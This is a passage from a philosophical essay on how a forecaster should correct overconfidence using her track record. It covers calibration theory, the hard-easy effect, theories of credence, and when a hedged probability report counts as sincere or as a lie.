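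Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) also found, in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, that a coherent person who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes should expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if she thinks they are independent. Dorst gives an example of dependent events in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*. An urn contains 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone is about to draw one coin and toss it ten times. You should be 60% confident of heads on each toss, but you know the tosses will land all heads or all tails, so you know you will be miscalibrated. Forecasts about ten bills that all depended on the same election would have a similar problem.

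According to Dawid, J. M. Harrison argued in 1977 that someone who suspects she is miscalibrated can never see two of her forecasts as independent, because she made both. Learning that one was wrong gives her reason to trust the other less. On this view, a person who makes a batch of forecasts and only later learns the results can coherently correct the next batch.

### Calling one's present self unreliable

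Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, raise a related problem that doesn't depend on long sequences of forecasts. They distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth very well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to give wrong answers. They prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably consider herself about a subject.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, retells an example from Egan and Elga. Prof. X, a geologist, studies Prof. Z's track record and concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. X then discovers that she is Z. Egan and Elga think she should change her geological opinions so that she no longer counts as an anti-expert. If she kept them all, she would be in much the same position as someone who said, "It's raining, but I believe that it isn't."

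The forecaster is right seven times in ten, so she isn't anti-reliable, as Prof. X is. But a simple version of the argument still applies to her. If she is 0.9 sure that the bill will pass, and knows that she is, then she thinks there is a 0.1 chance that it will fail. She can't also think that this chance is 0.3, because then her credence that the bill will pass would be 0.7.

Some philosophers deny that people must think well of their current opinions. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, describes cases in which believing oneself to be an anti-expert makes a real person more rational. In an example from Christensen, psychologists tell him that, like millions of other people, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. Even if he does, the chance that he really is the Messiah must be less than one in a million. So it seems that he should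 consider his own credence too high even while he has it.

Roush replies that Egan and Elga overlook that reliability is a property of beliefs, which makes a judgment about one's own reliability a belief about a belief. In her framework, the forecaster can be 0.9 sure of the bill and also nearly certain that its objective probability is 0.7. This violates the Principal Principle, which requires the forecaster's credence to match the objective probability. But it doesn't violate the laws of probability, which treat "the objective probability is 0.7" as another proposition. Roush thinks this matters because nobody can update on a contradiction, so if it were incoherent to admit you were unreliable, you could never learn from the news that you were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* credit the same higher-order approach with avoiding Dawid's conclusion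 that a forecaster must ignore a bad record.

There is a limit to how long the forecaster can stay in this state, though. Suppose she obeys Cal, so that her credence in the bill is 0.7 on the condition that she is 0.9 sure and that her curve gives 0.7. Let *b* be her credence that the condition holds. Even if she were certain that the bill would pass in every other case, her overall credence could be at most

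0.7*b* + 1 × (1 − *b*) = 1 − 0.3*b*

For this to be 0.9, *b* can't be more than a third. So she can coherently obey Cal and be 0.9 sure only while she has yet to learn part of the condition, either her record or the fact that she is 0.9 sure. If she has learned both and is still 0.9 sure, she violates either Cal or the laws of probability. And if she violates Cal, conditionalization alone won't take her to 0.7, because it would need a conditional credence of 0.7, which she doesn't have. She can believe that she is unreliable, as Roush argues, but a coherent person who fully accepted this would already have lowered her confidence about the bill.

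### Correcting the correction

Suppose the forecaster's record also shows that when she felt 70% sure, she was right 60% of the time. She has just moved from 90% to 70%. If she now looks up 70% in the record, she will move to 60%. In the invented record from earlier, her 60% forecasts came true 60% of the time, so she would stop there, but with a worse curve she could keep correcting until she reached 50%.

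*Skepticism about Reasoning* (Roush, Allen and Herbert, 2012) discusses a worry of this kind that goes back to David Hume. Checking your reasoning is itself reasoning, so you can check that too. If every check lowers your confidence a little, you might end up with none.

For the forecaster, 60% is the wrong answer. Of the bills she felt 90% sure about, 70% passed, and consulting the curve again doesn't change that. The 60% figure is the pass rate for bills that seemed 70% likely to her when she first read the news.

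Roush's solution is to require new evidence for each correction, drawn from the track record of the judgment being corrected. To correct her 70%, the forecaster needs a record of cases in which she felt 90% sure *and* then moved to 70%. A third correction would require cases that had gone through both earlier steps. The relevant record gets smaller each time, and she should stop when she has no more evidence of the right kind. Roush suspects that this often happens after the first step. She compares the procedure to ordinary updating, where a person changes her mind whenever new evidence comes in but never counts the same evidence twice. She suggests that chronic second-guessers mistakenly assume they are asking the same question at every stage, and so think they have evidence for further corrections when they don't.

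With numerical forecasts, the evidence for further correction soon runs out. Say the forecaster has corrected forty forecasts from 90% to 70%, and 26 of those bills passed, which is 65%. If 70% were the right probability, 26 or fewer would still pass about 30% of the time, so she has almost no reason to take off another five points.

She may also eventually need a new curve because her feelings of confidence have changed. After a few years of being told that she is overconfident, she might start to feel less sure. Bills that used to feel 90% certain would feel 80% certain, and the old curve would no longer describe her. She would have to compare her new feelings of confidence with what happened, because looking up her corrected number on the old curve wouldn't show her the change.

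### Whether the record applies to this bill

A long record can still mislead if this bill isn't like the ones in it. The best-known example in calibration research is the hard-easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Kadane and Fischhoff describe studies with two-option questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. People's confidence was typically too high when they got about 60% right and too low when they got about 80% right. One plausible explanation is that they expected to get around 70% right and didn't adjust enough when the test was harder or easier. A person who corrected her easy answers with a curve from hard questions would lower her confidence when she should raise it.

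Dorst found a large effect of this kind. He gave 200 US residents random pairs of the country's twenty largest cities and asked which city had more people and how confident they were. He then split the questions into those with more than 75% correct answers and those with less. The last column below shows what would happen if everyone lowered their confidence by 11.8 points, the average overconfidence on the whole test.

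| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Confidence minus 11.8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% | 63.3% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% | 72.9% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

The correction works for the test as a whole, but it leaves people about 18 points too confident on hard questions. On easy questions, people were already 7 points underconfident, and the correction increases that to 19.

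A test-taker couldn't have avoided this just by using two curves, because Dorst sorted the questions after seeing the answers. Sorting this way also produces some of the effect by itself. In an extreme case, if you look only at the questions someone got wrong, she will seem overconfident however sensible she was.

Dorst makes the point more precisely with a simulation in which Bianca can tell exactly how biased each of a set of coins is and predicts how they will land. Over all the simulated tests, she is perfectly calibrated. But her average confidence was 72.7% in the tests where only 60% of her predictions came true, and 77% in those where 90% did. She does badly on some tests partly because they contain more coins that are close to fair and partly because of bad luck. She can see only the first of these, so her confidence changes much less than her results do.

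So rational people can show the overconfidence effect, and finding it in a study doesn't establish that the participants were irrational. Dorst reserves "overconfident" for people who are surer than their evidence warrants. Someone whose geography teacher gave her an outdated textbook may be wrong far more often than she expects without being overconfident in this sense. Dorst thinks researchers should work out how far rational people would depart from perfect calibration on a given test, and compare participants with that benchmark.

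Dorst's own study doesn't settle how rational its participants were. Their results were further from calibration than those of a perfect Bianca. Adding large random errors to her readings of the coins gave a good match, but the model rarely produced such low scores. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had 51.5% or fewer correct answers, while the real participants got 45.2% of the hard questions right. Dorst suspects that people's evidence about cities was misleading in ways that affected many answers at once. A model that allowed for this also fitted well, but he thought of applying it only after seeing the data, and he warns readers to treat it with caution.

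The forecaster can correct her number without knowing whether she was irrational. If her 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time because her usual newspaper is unreliable, she has as much reason to say "70%" as she would if the cause were bad reasoning. Dorst agrees that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong people have been and how they can do better.

She needs to know whether the cause of her past errors is still there. If most of them date from one year in which a single bad source misled her about many bills, she can learn less from a hundred forecasts than she could from a hundred independent ones, and a full correction to 70% may be too large. She could make a smaller correction by using Roush's weighted average for uncertain curves.

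She should also check whether the 70% combines different kinds of bill. Suppose that of her hundred forecasts at 90%, sixty were about routine bills, of which 54 passed, and forty were about contested bills, of which 16 passed. Seventy passed in all, but that includes 90% of the routine bills and only 40% of the contested ones, so 70% is a bad forecast for either kind. If she can tell in advance which kind this bill is, she should use the matching figure. Roush likewise advises using the most specific group of cases that seems relevant and for which there is data. But forty forecasts give a less precise figure than a hundred, and if she divides them further, by party or by committee, she will soon have too few to learn from.

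## Which number is the agent's credence after the correction

A forecaster can accept every step of the case for 70% and still feel 90% sure. She has read her record, found no reason to treat this bill as an exception, and written "70%" on the form. But when she thinks about the bill itself, its passage may seem as close to certain as before, just as two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. What her credence is now depends on what makes a number someone's credence.

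### Feelings, bets and plans

If a credence is a feeling, the forecaster's is still 0.9, and she can tell by introspection. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey in rejecting the view that credences are feelings, because it doesn't account for how beliefs affect what people do. On Ramsey's view, a credence is a disposition to act as if something is true, and a person with a higher credence will risk more on it. The forecaster should therefore find hers by asking how much she would stake on the bill passing, not how vivid its passage seems.

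People can be wrong about dispositions of this kind. Roush imagines a racketeer's wife who sincerely tells a detective that her husband is just a businessman, though deep down she doesn't believe it. So the forecaster could be mistaken whether she sincerely says "I've come down to 70%" or "I'm really still at 90%".

Betting is the traditional alternative to introspection. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* gives the standard definition, on which your credence in a claim is *n* if you would buy or sell, for *n* units of value, a bet that pays one unit if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Setting aside complications about the value of money, a forecaster who would pay up to 70 cents for a bet on the bill that pays $1 has a credence of 0.7.

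There are well-known counterexamples to the idea that people's choices reveal their credences. A Zen monk who is indifferent among all things has opinions about which mountain he is looking at, but no bet on them would interest him. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Jackson concludes that betting is a useful but imperfect guide. The forecaster might turn down a bet at 80 cents only because she is tired of losing, or because her employer makes everyone bet at the corrected figure.

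**Planning** is a less artificial test. Suppose she will lose $100,000 if the bill fails, and can prevent the loss by spending $20,000 now. At a credence of 0.9, she expects to lose $10,000 by doing nothing, so the precaution isn't worth it. At 0.7 she expects to lose $30,000, so it is. (This assumes that she cares only about the average result. A cautious person might pay at 0.9 too.) If she writes "70%" for her client but doesn't spend the $20,000, that is some evidence that her own credence is still 0.9.

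**Surprise** is harder to use. She can learn little from one failed bill, since even at 0.9 she should expect one in ten to fail. She can learn more from ten unrelated bills, because three or more failures would be unusual at 0.9 but have about a 62% chance at 0.7. Even then, her surprise may follow the stubborn feeling rather than her credence, much as the person leaving the room isn't acting on a belief about cockroaches.

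The forecaster's further reasoning is better evidence of her credence, because it is hard to fake without noticing. Suppose a farm subsidy has an 80% chance of starting if the bill passes and no chance otherwise. If her credence in the bill is 0.9, she should be 72% sure of the subsidy, and if it is 0.7, she should be 56% sure. If she changes 0.9 to 0.7 only when she fills in the form, she will tend to arrive at 72%, because she still reasons from 0.9.

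The signs of a person's credence, such as how they bet and how sure they feel, can point to different numbers. Gertler, in *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, favors Eric Schwitzgebel's account, on which believing something means fitting closely enough the pattern of acting, reasoning and feeling typical of that belief. If the same goes for credences, a forecaster who bets, plans and reasons as if 70% sure while feeling 90% sure fits most of the pattern for a credence of 0.7.

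### Scoring the report

Another way to find her credence is to score her forecast and see what she chooses to write. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. Lower is better. If her credence is 0.7 and she reports 0.7, her expected score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

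The other combinations work the same way:

| Her credence | Expected score if she reports 0.7 | Expected score if she reports 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

If an agent has credence *c* and reports *r*, her expected score is *c*(1 − *c*) + (*r* − *c*)², where lower is better. Her report affects only the second term, which is smallest when *r* = *c*, so she expects to do best by reporting her credence, whatever it is. A report that differs from her credence by 0.2 raises her expected score by 0.04.

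So if she cares only about her score, her choice is evidence of the credence she is acting on, but it doesn't settle which credence she ought to have. The 0.09 in the table is lower than the 0.21 only because a person who is 0.9 sure expects to be right more often than one who is 0.7 sure. Her record does favor 0.7. Over a hundred forecasts of which seventy came true, saying "90%" every time scores 0.25 on average, and saying "70%" scores 0.21. If ninety had come true, "90%" would have scored better under the same rule.

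This makes one version of substitution hard to defend. Suppose she says, "I'm still 90% sure, but I'll write 70% because it will score better." With a credence of 0.9, she should expect 70% to score worse, since 0.7 has a better expected score than 0.9 on this bill only if her credence is below 0.8. She needs some other motive for writing 70%, such as an employer's rule or a wish to give her client the figure he would trust.

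### A degree of confidence or a belief about probability

Philosophers traditionally treat the number in a credence as a measure of how strongly the forecaster holds an attitude to a proposition, such as that the bill will pass. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, instead treat the number as part of what she believes. On their view, a credence of 0.7 that the bill will pass is a belief that the bill is 70% likely to pass, where "likely" refers to evidential probability, or how well evidence supports a claim.

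If a credence is a belief about probability, a forecaster who really believes that the bill is 70% likely to pass already has a credence of 0.7, however sure she feels. On the traditional view, that belief and her confidence that the bill will pass are separate states, so she could hold the belief and still be 0.9 confident.

It matters exactly what she believes, though. She could believe that forecasts she feels this sure about come true 70% of the time without drawing any conclusion about this bill. She could also believe that the news makes the bill 90% likely, which is a belief about a particular body of evidence. Buchanan and Dogramaci distinguish beliefs of that second kind from credences, which drive action directly. In their example, a meteorologist knows that the data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but also knows that a drug has disrupted their ability to interpret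 the data. The meteorologist's credence in rain is ½, even though they don't think the data support ½. Likewise, the forecaster could think the news supports 90% and have a credence of 0.7, because her record is also part of her evidence.

Ordinary speech gives the belief theory some support, since people report someone's confidence by saying that she thinks rain is 70% likely. The theory may also explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. On this theory, someone who is 75% confident of rain and 75% confident of no rain has two beliefs that can't both be true. Jackson also reports an argument against the theory from Keith Frankish, that small children and animals have degrees of confidence but no concept of probability. A dog, for example, can be pretty confident that it is about to go for a walk. Defenders reply that such creatures either have simple concepts like "probably"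 or don't have credences at all.

*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) addresses a different objection. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if a certain enormous prime number ends in 1 or 3. The number must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and what she knows about it determines which, but she hasn't done the calculation. She therefore knows that the evidential probability of delivery is either 0 or 1. Yet her credence seems to be 0.5, even though she doesn't believe the evidential probability is 0.5.

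Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* that delivery is 50% likely without believing it. Accepting something means relying on it for some purpose, as an engineer might rely on Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while knowing they aren't strictly true. Lennertz leaves open whether acceptance is a kind of credence or Amy is only acting as if she had a credence of 0.5, but sees some reason to prefer the second option.

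The forecaster isn't in Amy's position, because 0.7 may well be the right probability given everything she knows. But she could still accept "70% likely" for filling in forms without believing it. If acceptance isn't credence, the belief theory doesn't guarantee that a forecaster who uses the corrected figure has changed her credence.

### Whether she can change it at will

The agent can decide to accept a figure, but perhaps not to have a credence. If someone offered her $1,000 to be 70% sure of something by noon, she could easily say that she was, but it is hard to see how she could make it true.

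Jackson knows of no psychological research on whether people can control their credences, and few philosophers have discussed it. Nicholas Wolterstorff has suggested in passing that people can deliberately maintain or strengthen their confidence despite doubts. John Pittard argues that people can choose how plausible they find things before looking at the evidence, but that would change many credences at once and wouldn't help much with a single bill.

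The forecaster may not need this sort of control. People who see rain believe it is raining without deciding to, and a bad record might lower her confidence in the same way. If it doesn't, she can try indirect methods. Gertler describes Diane, who concludes from philosophical arguments that nobody is morally responsible for anything, but then scratches an oil executive's SUV because she thinks he deserves it. Diane takes up meditation and eventually stops blaming people. Gertler argues that Diane's new attitude is her own and that she is responsible for it, even though she reached it by a non-rational method. On this view, if the forecaster reread a list of her failed forecasts every morning until she was 70% sure of bills like this one, 70% would be her own credence too.

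### Treating oneself as another person

Rereading the list is something she might equally recommend to an overconfident colleague. Roush thinks that people should treat their own beliefs as they would treat anyone else's, and calls this the Reverse Golden Rule. Suppose that a colleague, Alice, is 0.9 sure that the bill will pass, and that Alice is right 70% of the time when she is this sure. If the forecaster knows nothing else about the bill, her credence should be 0.7. With *A* for Alice's credences and *P* for the forecaster's own:

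P(*q* | A(*q*) = 0.9 and PR(*q* | A(*q*) = 0.9) = 0.7) = 0.7

Replacing *A* with *P* gives Cal, the rule for correcting her own confidence.

After the forecaster accounts for Alice's unreliability, Alice is still at 0.9 and the forecaster is at 0.7, which is fine because they are different people. But the forecaster can't leave her own credence at 0.9 when she corrects for her own unreliability, because her beliefs about the bill and about herself have to fit together in a single set of probabilities. Roush describes the result as having "both full identity with and full distance from myself". On this account, a proper correction is a revision. If she does the calculation for herself as she would for Alice and stops there, she has only made a substitution.

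In *Replies to Critics*, Moran (2007) gives reasons to be wary of this outside view of oneself. He distinguishes discovering what one believes from making up one's mind. Normally, a person answers "Do I believe that the bill will pass?" by considering whether it will pass, and once she has reached a conclusion there is "no further thing" she must do to make it her belief. If she does have to work on herself, as Diane did, she can't say with the usual authority what she believes and has to wait and see whether the treatment worked.

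His example is a gambler who has resolved to stay away from the tables tonight. The gambler's past resolutions have failed, so nobody believes him, and he has to admit they are right. He can predict what he will do from his record, but he can no longer know it by deciding. Similarly, a forecaster who says "My record is 70%, so I suppose I'm 70% sure" has drawn a conclusion about herself but hasn't made up her mind about the bill.

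The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the gambler's record is evidence only about what he will do, while hers is also evidence about bills. She was this sure of a hundred bills and thirty of them failed, which is a good reason to doubt that this one will pass, so she can use her record in making up her mind about the bill. Moran's distinction counts against her only if she stops at a fact about herself, such as "I'll probably have come down to 70% by Friday."

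Even for actions, the two kinds of thinking may not be as separate as the gambler suggests. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) agrees that predicting a decision is different from making it. If neuroscientists with a chip in your brain assure you that they will make you decide to go for a walk, you can be confident that you will go, but you still have to decide. She argues, however, that the prediction needn't interfere with the decision. You might believe a friend who says you will end up adopting a child, and keep believing it while you are still deciding. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, Stephen White (2020) similarly allows some use of self-prediction in deciding what to do.

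For Hieronymi, a problem arises when a person's prediction and her reasons for acting point to different futures, since only one of them can happen. She compares this to having strong reasons to think both that the butler is guilty and that he is innocent. A forecaster who gets 0.9 from the news and 0.7 from her record is in a similar position. The forecaster can use her record without error, but she has a problem if she keeps relying on both numbers.

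### Telling a moved credence from a corrected report

To find out whether she is doing that, she can compare her choices in several settings:

| Test | If her credence is 0.9 | If her credence is 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A prize if the bill passes, or if a wheel with an 80% chance of winning comes up "win" | Chooses the bill | Chooses the wheel |
| $20,000 to prevent a $100,000 loss if the bill fails | Keeps the money | Pays |
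| Chance of the subsidy | 72% | 56% |
| A private forecast of 70% or 90%, with only the Brier score at stake | Writes 90% | Writes 70% |

She can also use the wheel to get a more exact figure. *Credence* suggests starting with a wheel that wins 51% of the time and imagining better and better wheels until she would rather bet on the wheel than on the claim. The winning percentage at which she switches is roughly her credence. *Credence* also suggests imagining that nobody will ever find out about the bet, which should help if she is embarrassed about her record.

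The agent shouldn't use bets to measure her credence in outcomes she controls. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) discusses an argument from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that a person's willingness to bet on her own choice depends on what she stands to gain, not on the odds. For example, a legislator with the deciding vote could bet that a bill will pass and then vote for it.

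If the forecaster acts on something close to 0.7 throughout, her credence has moved, even if the bill still feels 90% certain. If 70% appears only on the form, she has corrected only her report. The case is harder if she uses 0.7 at work and 0.9 for her own money. Michael Bratman's account of acceptance, which Lennertz draws on, separates what a person accepts from what she believes. What she accepts can vary with the setting, respond to practical considerations and change at will, whereas her beliefs normally stay the same across settings and are meant to fit the truth. If she would go straight back to 90% once her employer dropped the rule about corrected forecasts, without learning anything new about the bill or her record, she had only accepted the 70%.

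## What makes a confidence report sincere

Suppose those tests show that the forecaster's credence never changed. She told her client "70%", but she bets, plans and reasons as if the bill were 90% likely to pass. Whether she lied to him depends on what state of mind "70%" expresses, but philosophers have mostly studied sincerity in plainer statements, such as "The bill will pass."

### From belief to degrees of belief

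On the standard view, a person who asserts something expresses a belief in it. In *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, Benton (2018) distinguishes asserting what you don't believe, which is insincere, from asserting what you believe to be false, which is lying.

Because belief comes in degrees, it seems too narrow to define lying as saying something you fully believe is false. In an example from Marsili's *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Kermit has a credence of 0.25 that there are chocolate cookies in the jar, but he tells his friend Elmo that there are some. Kermit seems to be lying, even though he only thinks it more likely than not that there are none.

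The philosopher Thomas Carson suggested two ways to widen the definition, and Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, finds problems with both:

- **The speaker believes the statement to be false or probably false.** Erwin asks Niels whether his cat is dead, and Niels, who is 0.6 sure that it is, says no. That seems to be a lie too, but 0.6 may be too low to count as "probably".
- **The speaker doesn't believe the statement to be true.** Nick, a politician who has no idea what "LGBT" stands for, tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. He has no opinion on whether this is true, so many philosophers would call it bullshit rather than a lie.

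Marsili's own proposal, the comparative insincerity condition, is that a liar must be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. Kermit and Niels meet this condition and Nick doesn't. In the later paper, the speaker must *take herself* to be more confident that it is false. This helps with people who are wrong about their own credences, because whether they are lying then depends on what they think their credences are.

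By this standard, the forecaster could say "The bill will pass" without lying if her credence was either 0.9 or 0.7. The standard only separates credences above 0.5 from those below it, so it doesn't determine which of her two numbers she may report.

### Harm to the listener's accuracy

In *Lying, risk and accuracy*, Krauss (2017) argues that people with accurate credences tend to get more of what they want, and that liars are to blame because they expect to make a listener's credence less accurate. Krauss calls this expected loss "expected epistemic damage". Under the proposed worse-off requirement, a speaker lies about something only if she expects a listener who trusts her to become less accurate about it.

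Suppose a speaker is 0.51 sure of a claim and her listener is at 0.5. She states the claim flatly, and he trusts her and moves to 0.8. The Brier score can illustrate the size of the damage, though Krauss doesn't rely on a particular measure of accuracy. Calculated from the speaker's credence, the listener's expected score is worse than her own by the squared difference between their credences. His move to 0.8 raises that difference in scores from 0.0001 to 0.0841. Krauss thinks she is to blame in exactly the way liars are, although Marsili's condition doesn't count her as a liar.

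Benton gives three cases against this. In one, Ann is certain that something is true, and she knows that Bob is certain that it's false. She tells him that it's false. She is plainly lying, but Bob can't become any less accurate than he already is. In another, Bob is only 0.9 sure that it's false, so there is room for damage and Krauss's requirement is met. Benton thinks the two cases should get the same verdict. In the last, Ann and Bob are both 0.8 sure that something is true, and Ann says so, expecting Bob to become slightly more confident. By her lights he'll then be too confident, so Krauss's account makes her blameworthy for trying to tell the truth. (The names are added here; Benton calls the two people A and B.)

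Marsili also replies that a definition of lying should match what people ordinarily call lies, and that the 0.51 case is too close to the borderline to test a definition. On Marsili's view, lying is wrong because it violates a norm of sincerity, and the violation is worse the surer the speaker is that her statement is false. But Marsili thinks Krauss's idea helps explain what is wrong with deception. A liar misrepresents her own credence and typically tries to give the listener an inaccurate one.

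The following case supports distinguishing whether a report is sincere from whether the speaker expects it to make the listener more accurate. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 0.9, she says "70%", and her client adopts that figure. If he started at 0.5, she should expect him to become more accurate, since his squared distance from her credence falls from 0.16 to 0.04. If he started at 0.85, she should expect him to become less accurate, since that squared distance rises from 0.0025 to 0.04. Her words and state of mind are the same in both cases, so it would be strange if her sincerity depended on where the client started.

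Krauss also assumes that people trust their own credences. Under that assumption, "I'm still at 0.9, but 70% is probably closer to the truth" is no better a defense of a 70% report than "70% will score better."

### What a hedged statement expresses

A number like "70%" works as a hedge, as "probably" and "perhaps" do. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili measures the insincerity of a hedged statement by the gap between the speaker's degree of belief and the degree their words express. Suppose George is 0.75 sure that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If "certainly" expresses a degree of belief of 1 and "perhaps" expresses 0.5, he misstates his own by 0.25 with either word.

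People tend to think "certainly" would be worse, though. Marsili's explanation is that such words also strengthen or weaken the speaker's commitment. Someone who says "Perhaps Plato will quit smoking tomorrow" has only raised a possibility. Even if she is sure he won't quit, she has misled her listener rather than lied.

Understating her confidence does not excuse a forecaster who says a bill has a 70% chance of passing when her credence is 0.9. She implies a 30% chance that it will fail, which is three times what she believes. A client who hopes it will fail would find her figure encouraging.

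Van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that a speaker who states something plainly signals that she knows it. A hedge instead signals that the speaker *or someone else* is in the position the hedge describes. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk adds that a hedge changes what attitude the listener has grounds to form and reduces the speaker's responsibility. So a client who hears "70%" has grounds for a credence of 0.7, and he can complain if the 70% was a bad estimate, but not merely because the bill fails. It still isn't clear whether the number describes the forecaster's own position or the position of anyone who has read her record.

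### Four sentences the forecaster might use

*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) describes assertion as an act in which a speaker commits to a proposition. A forecaster who says only "70%" hasn't made clear which proposition she is committing to. She could instead use one of the full sentences below, each of which has to match something different.

**"I feel 90% sure"** has to match her impression of the bill. She can say it sincerely whatever she would bet.

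When a speaker says "I am 70% sure", the number has to match her credence. If she is wrong about her own credence, the number can match what she believes her credence to be without matching what she would act on, and in that case she has made an honest mistake.

**"It is 70% likely"** is harder, because it can express a credence or describe the evidence. Marsili discusses a similar ambiguity in "Certainly it is raining in England." If this means "I am certain that it is raining in England," someone who says it while thinking that rain is only probable has lied, because she knows she isn't certain. Marsili thinks that is too harsh, and that such words usually express a degree of belief without describing it, though they can do either. Likewise, "It is 70% likely" usually expresses a credence of 0.7, but the forecaster could use it to describe how strongly all her evidence, including her record,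 supports the bill's passage. It is then sincere only if it matches her belief about the evidence. On Buchanan and Dogramaci's theory, both readings have the same condition for sincerity, because believing that the bill is 70% likely to pass is the same as having a credence of 0.7.

A forecaster who says "People like me are right 70% of the time here" is sincere only if she believes that is their track record. She can believe this whatever she thinks about a particular bill. Strictly, she has evidence only about herself, so "Forecasts I feel this sure about come true 70% of the time" would be safer.

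The table assumes that she knows her own state of mind. In the "credence moved" column, her feeling of being 90% sure has faded as her credence moved. If she still feels 90% sure after her credence has moved, her feeling and her credence are two separate states that don't match.

| Sentence | Credence moved to 0.7 | Credence stayed at 0.9 | Two states: impression 90%, considered view 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
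| "I feel 90% sure" | Insincere | Sincere | Sincere |
| "I am 70% sure" | Sincere | Insincere | Sincere |
| "It is 70% likely" | Sincere | Insincere if it expresses her credence; sincere if it describes the evidence and she believes it | Sincere |
| "People like me are right 70% of the time here" | Sincere | Sincere, but may mislead | Sincere |

The last sentence may mislead because her client asked whether the bill will pass. If she answers with a fact about her record, he'll naturally assume she thinks it applies to this bill. If she privately thinks this bill is an exception, she has left him with a false impression even though she believes what she said.

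A bare "70%" is ambiguous because it could be short for any of the last three sentences in the table. If her credence has stayed at 0.9, only some of those sentences are sincere. An agreement can settle which meaning she intends. If she and her client both know that her employer requires every forecaster to look up a corrected figure, she can sincerely say "70%" to report the procedure's result, whatever her own credence. Without such an agreement, he'll probably take it as her opinion.

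### Saying 70% to win a calibration score

A forecaster who wants a better record might also say "70%" without believing it. Seidenfeld, who published the early version of the theorem about global recalibration, warned that scoring people on their calibration over a short run tempts them to do this.

Suppose a forecaster is given ten unrelated bills. After taking her record into account, she is 0.9 sure that each of six routine bills will pass and 0.4 sure of each of four contested ones, so she expects seven to pass. Her client groups the bills by the number she gave, squares the difference between that number and the share of the group that passed, and averages the result over all the bills. This average is her calibration score, and lower is better.

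| Her forecasts | Expected calibration score | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% for routine bills, 40% for contested ones | 0.033 | 0.15 |
| 70% for all ten | 0.015 | 0.21 |

She can expect to cut her calibration score by more than half by pretending she can't tell the two kinds of bill apart, because good and bad luck cancel out better in one group of ten than in separate groups of six and four. As Seidenfeld put it, the score gives her a reason to act as if she were ignoring some of her evidence and use the more predictable frequencies of a larger class of cases. The Brier score removes this incentive, as the last column shows.

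Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 about a routine bill, after making any correction that her record calls for, and doesn't think her evidence supports 0.7. If she says "It is 70% likely," she sounds just like someone who has corrected an overconfident 90%, but her statement is insincere whether we read it as a report of her credence or of what she thinks her evidence supports.

A longer run doesn't completely solve the problem, because a client still can't infer from good calibration that a forecaster has been telling him what she thinks. *Calibeating* has an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says "100%" and "0%" on alternate days and is always right, while another says "50%" every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, though their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. If the first forecaster started saying "50%" every day, her calibration would still be perfect, but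 none of those forecasts would be sincere. Foster and Hart's *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* studies the general technique of choosing forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve.

### Labelling impressions and beliefs

Someone with two numbers can avoid much of this trouble by saying which one she is giving. People on a few related blogs and forums have tried to make a habit of this since 2008, when Rolf Nelson, a commenter on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in other people's. Finney asked readers to suggest one in *Naming beliefs* (2008), and remarked that this is arguably the more helpful kind of belief to know.

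According to the forum entry *Independent impression*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that name, which eventually caught on, and also "uncorrected impression", which would have suited the forecaster better. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended distinguishing "individual impressions", based on evidence a person has verified, from "beliefs", which also draw on other people's impressions. Robin Hanson liked the idea but pointed out that there are many steps between the two. For example, it is unclear whether something you recently looked up in an encyclopedia is your impression or your belief.

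People made little use of the distinction until around 2017, when Katja Grace applied it in several posts. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, independently drew an equivalent distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". In Lewis's example, a speaker says that his credence by his own lights is 0.8, but that his actual credence is 0.6 once he accounts for his peers' views. Michael Aird's 2021 post *Independent impressions* recommends being clear about which of the two you are reporting, and basing decisions on the all-things-considered belief.

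The main purpose of the labels is to stop people from counting the same opinion twice. Aaron Gertler (2018), in *EA Concepts*, describes two equally good weather forecasters, Aaron and Max. Aaron's impression is that there is a 60% chance of rain, and Max's is 80%. Aaron speaks first, so Max averages the two to get 70%. Max then reports the 70%, and Aaron averages it with his own 60% to get 65%. Aaron ended up too low because he counted his own impression twice, once directly and once as part of Max's 70%.

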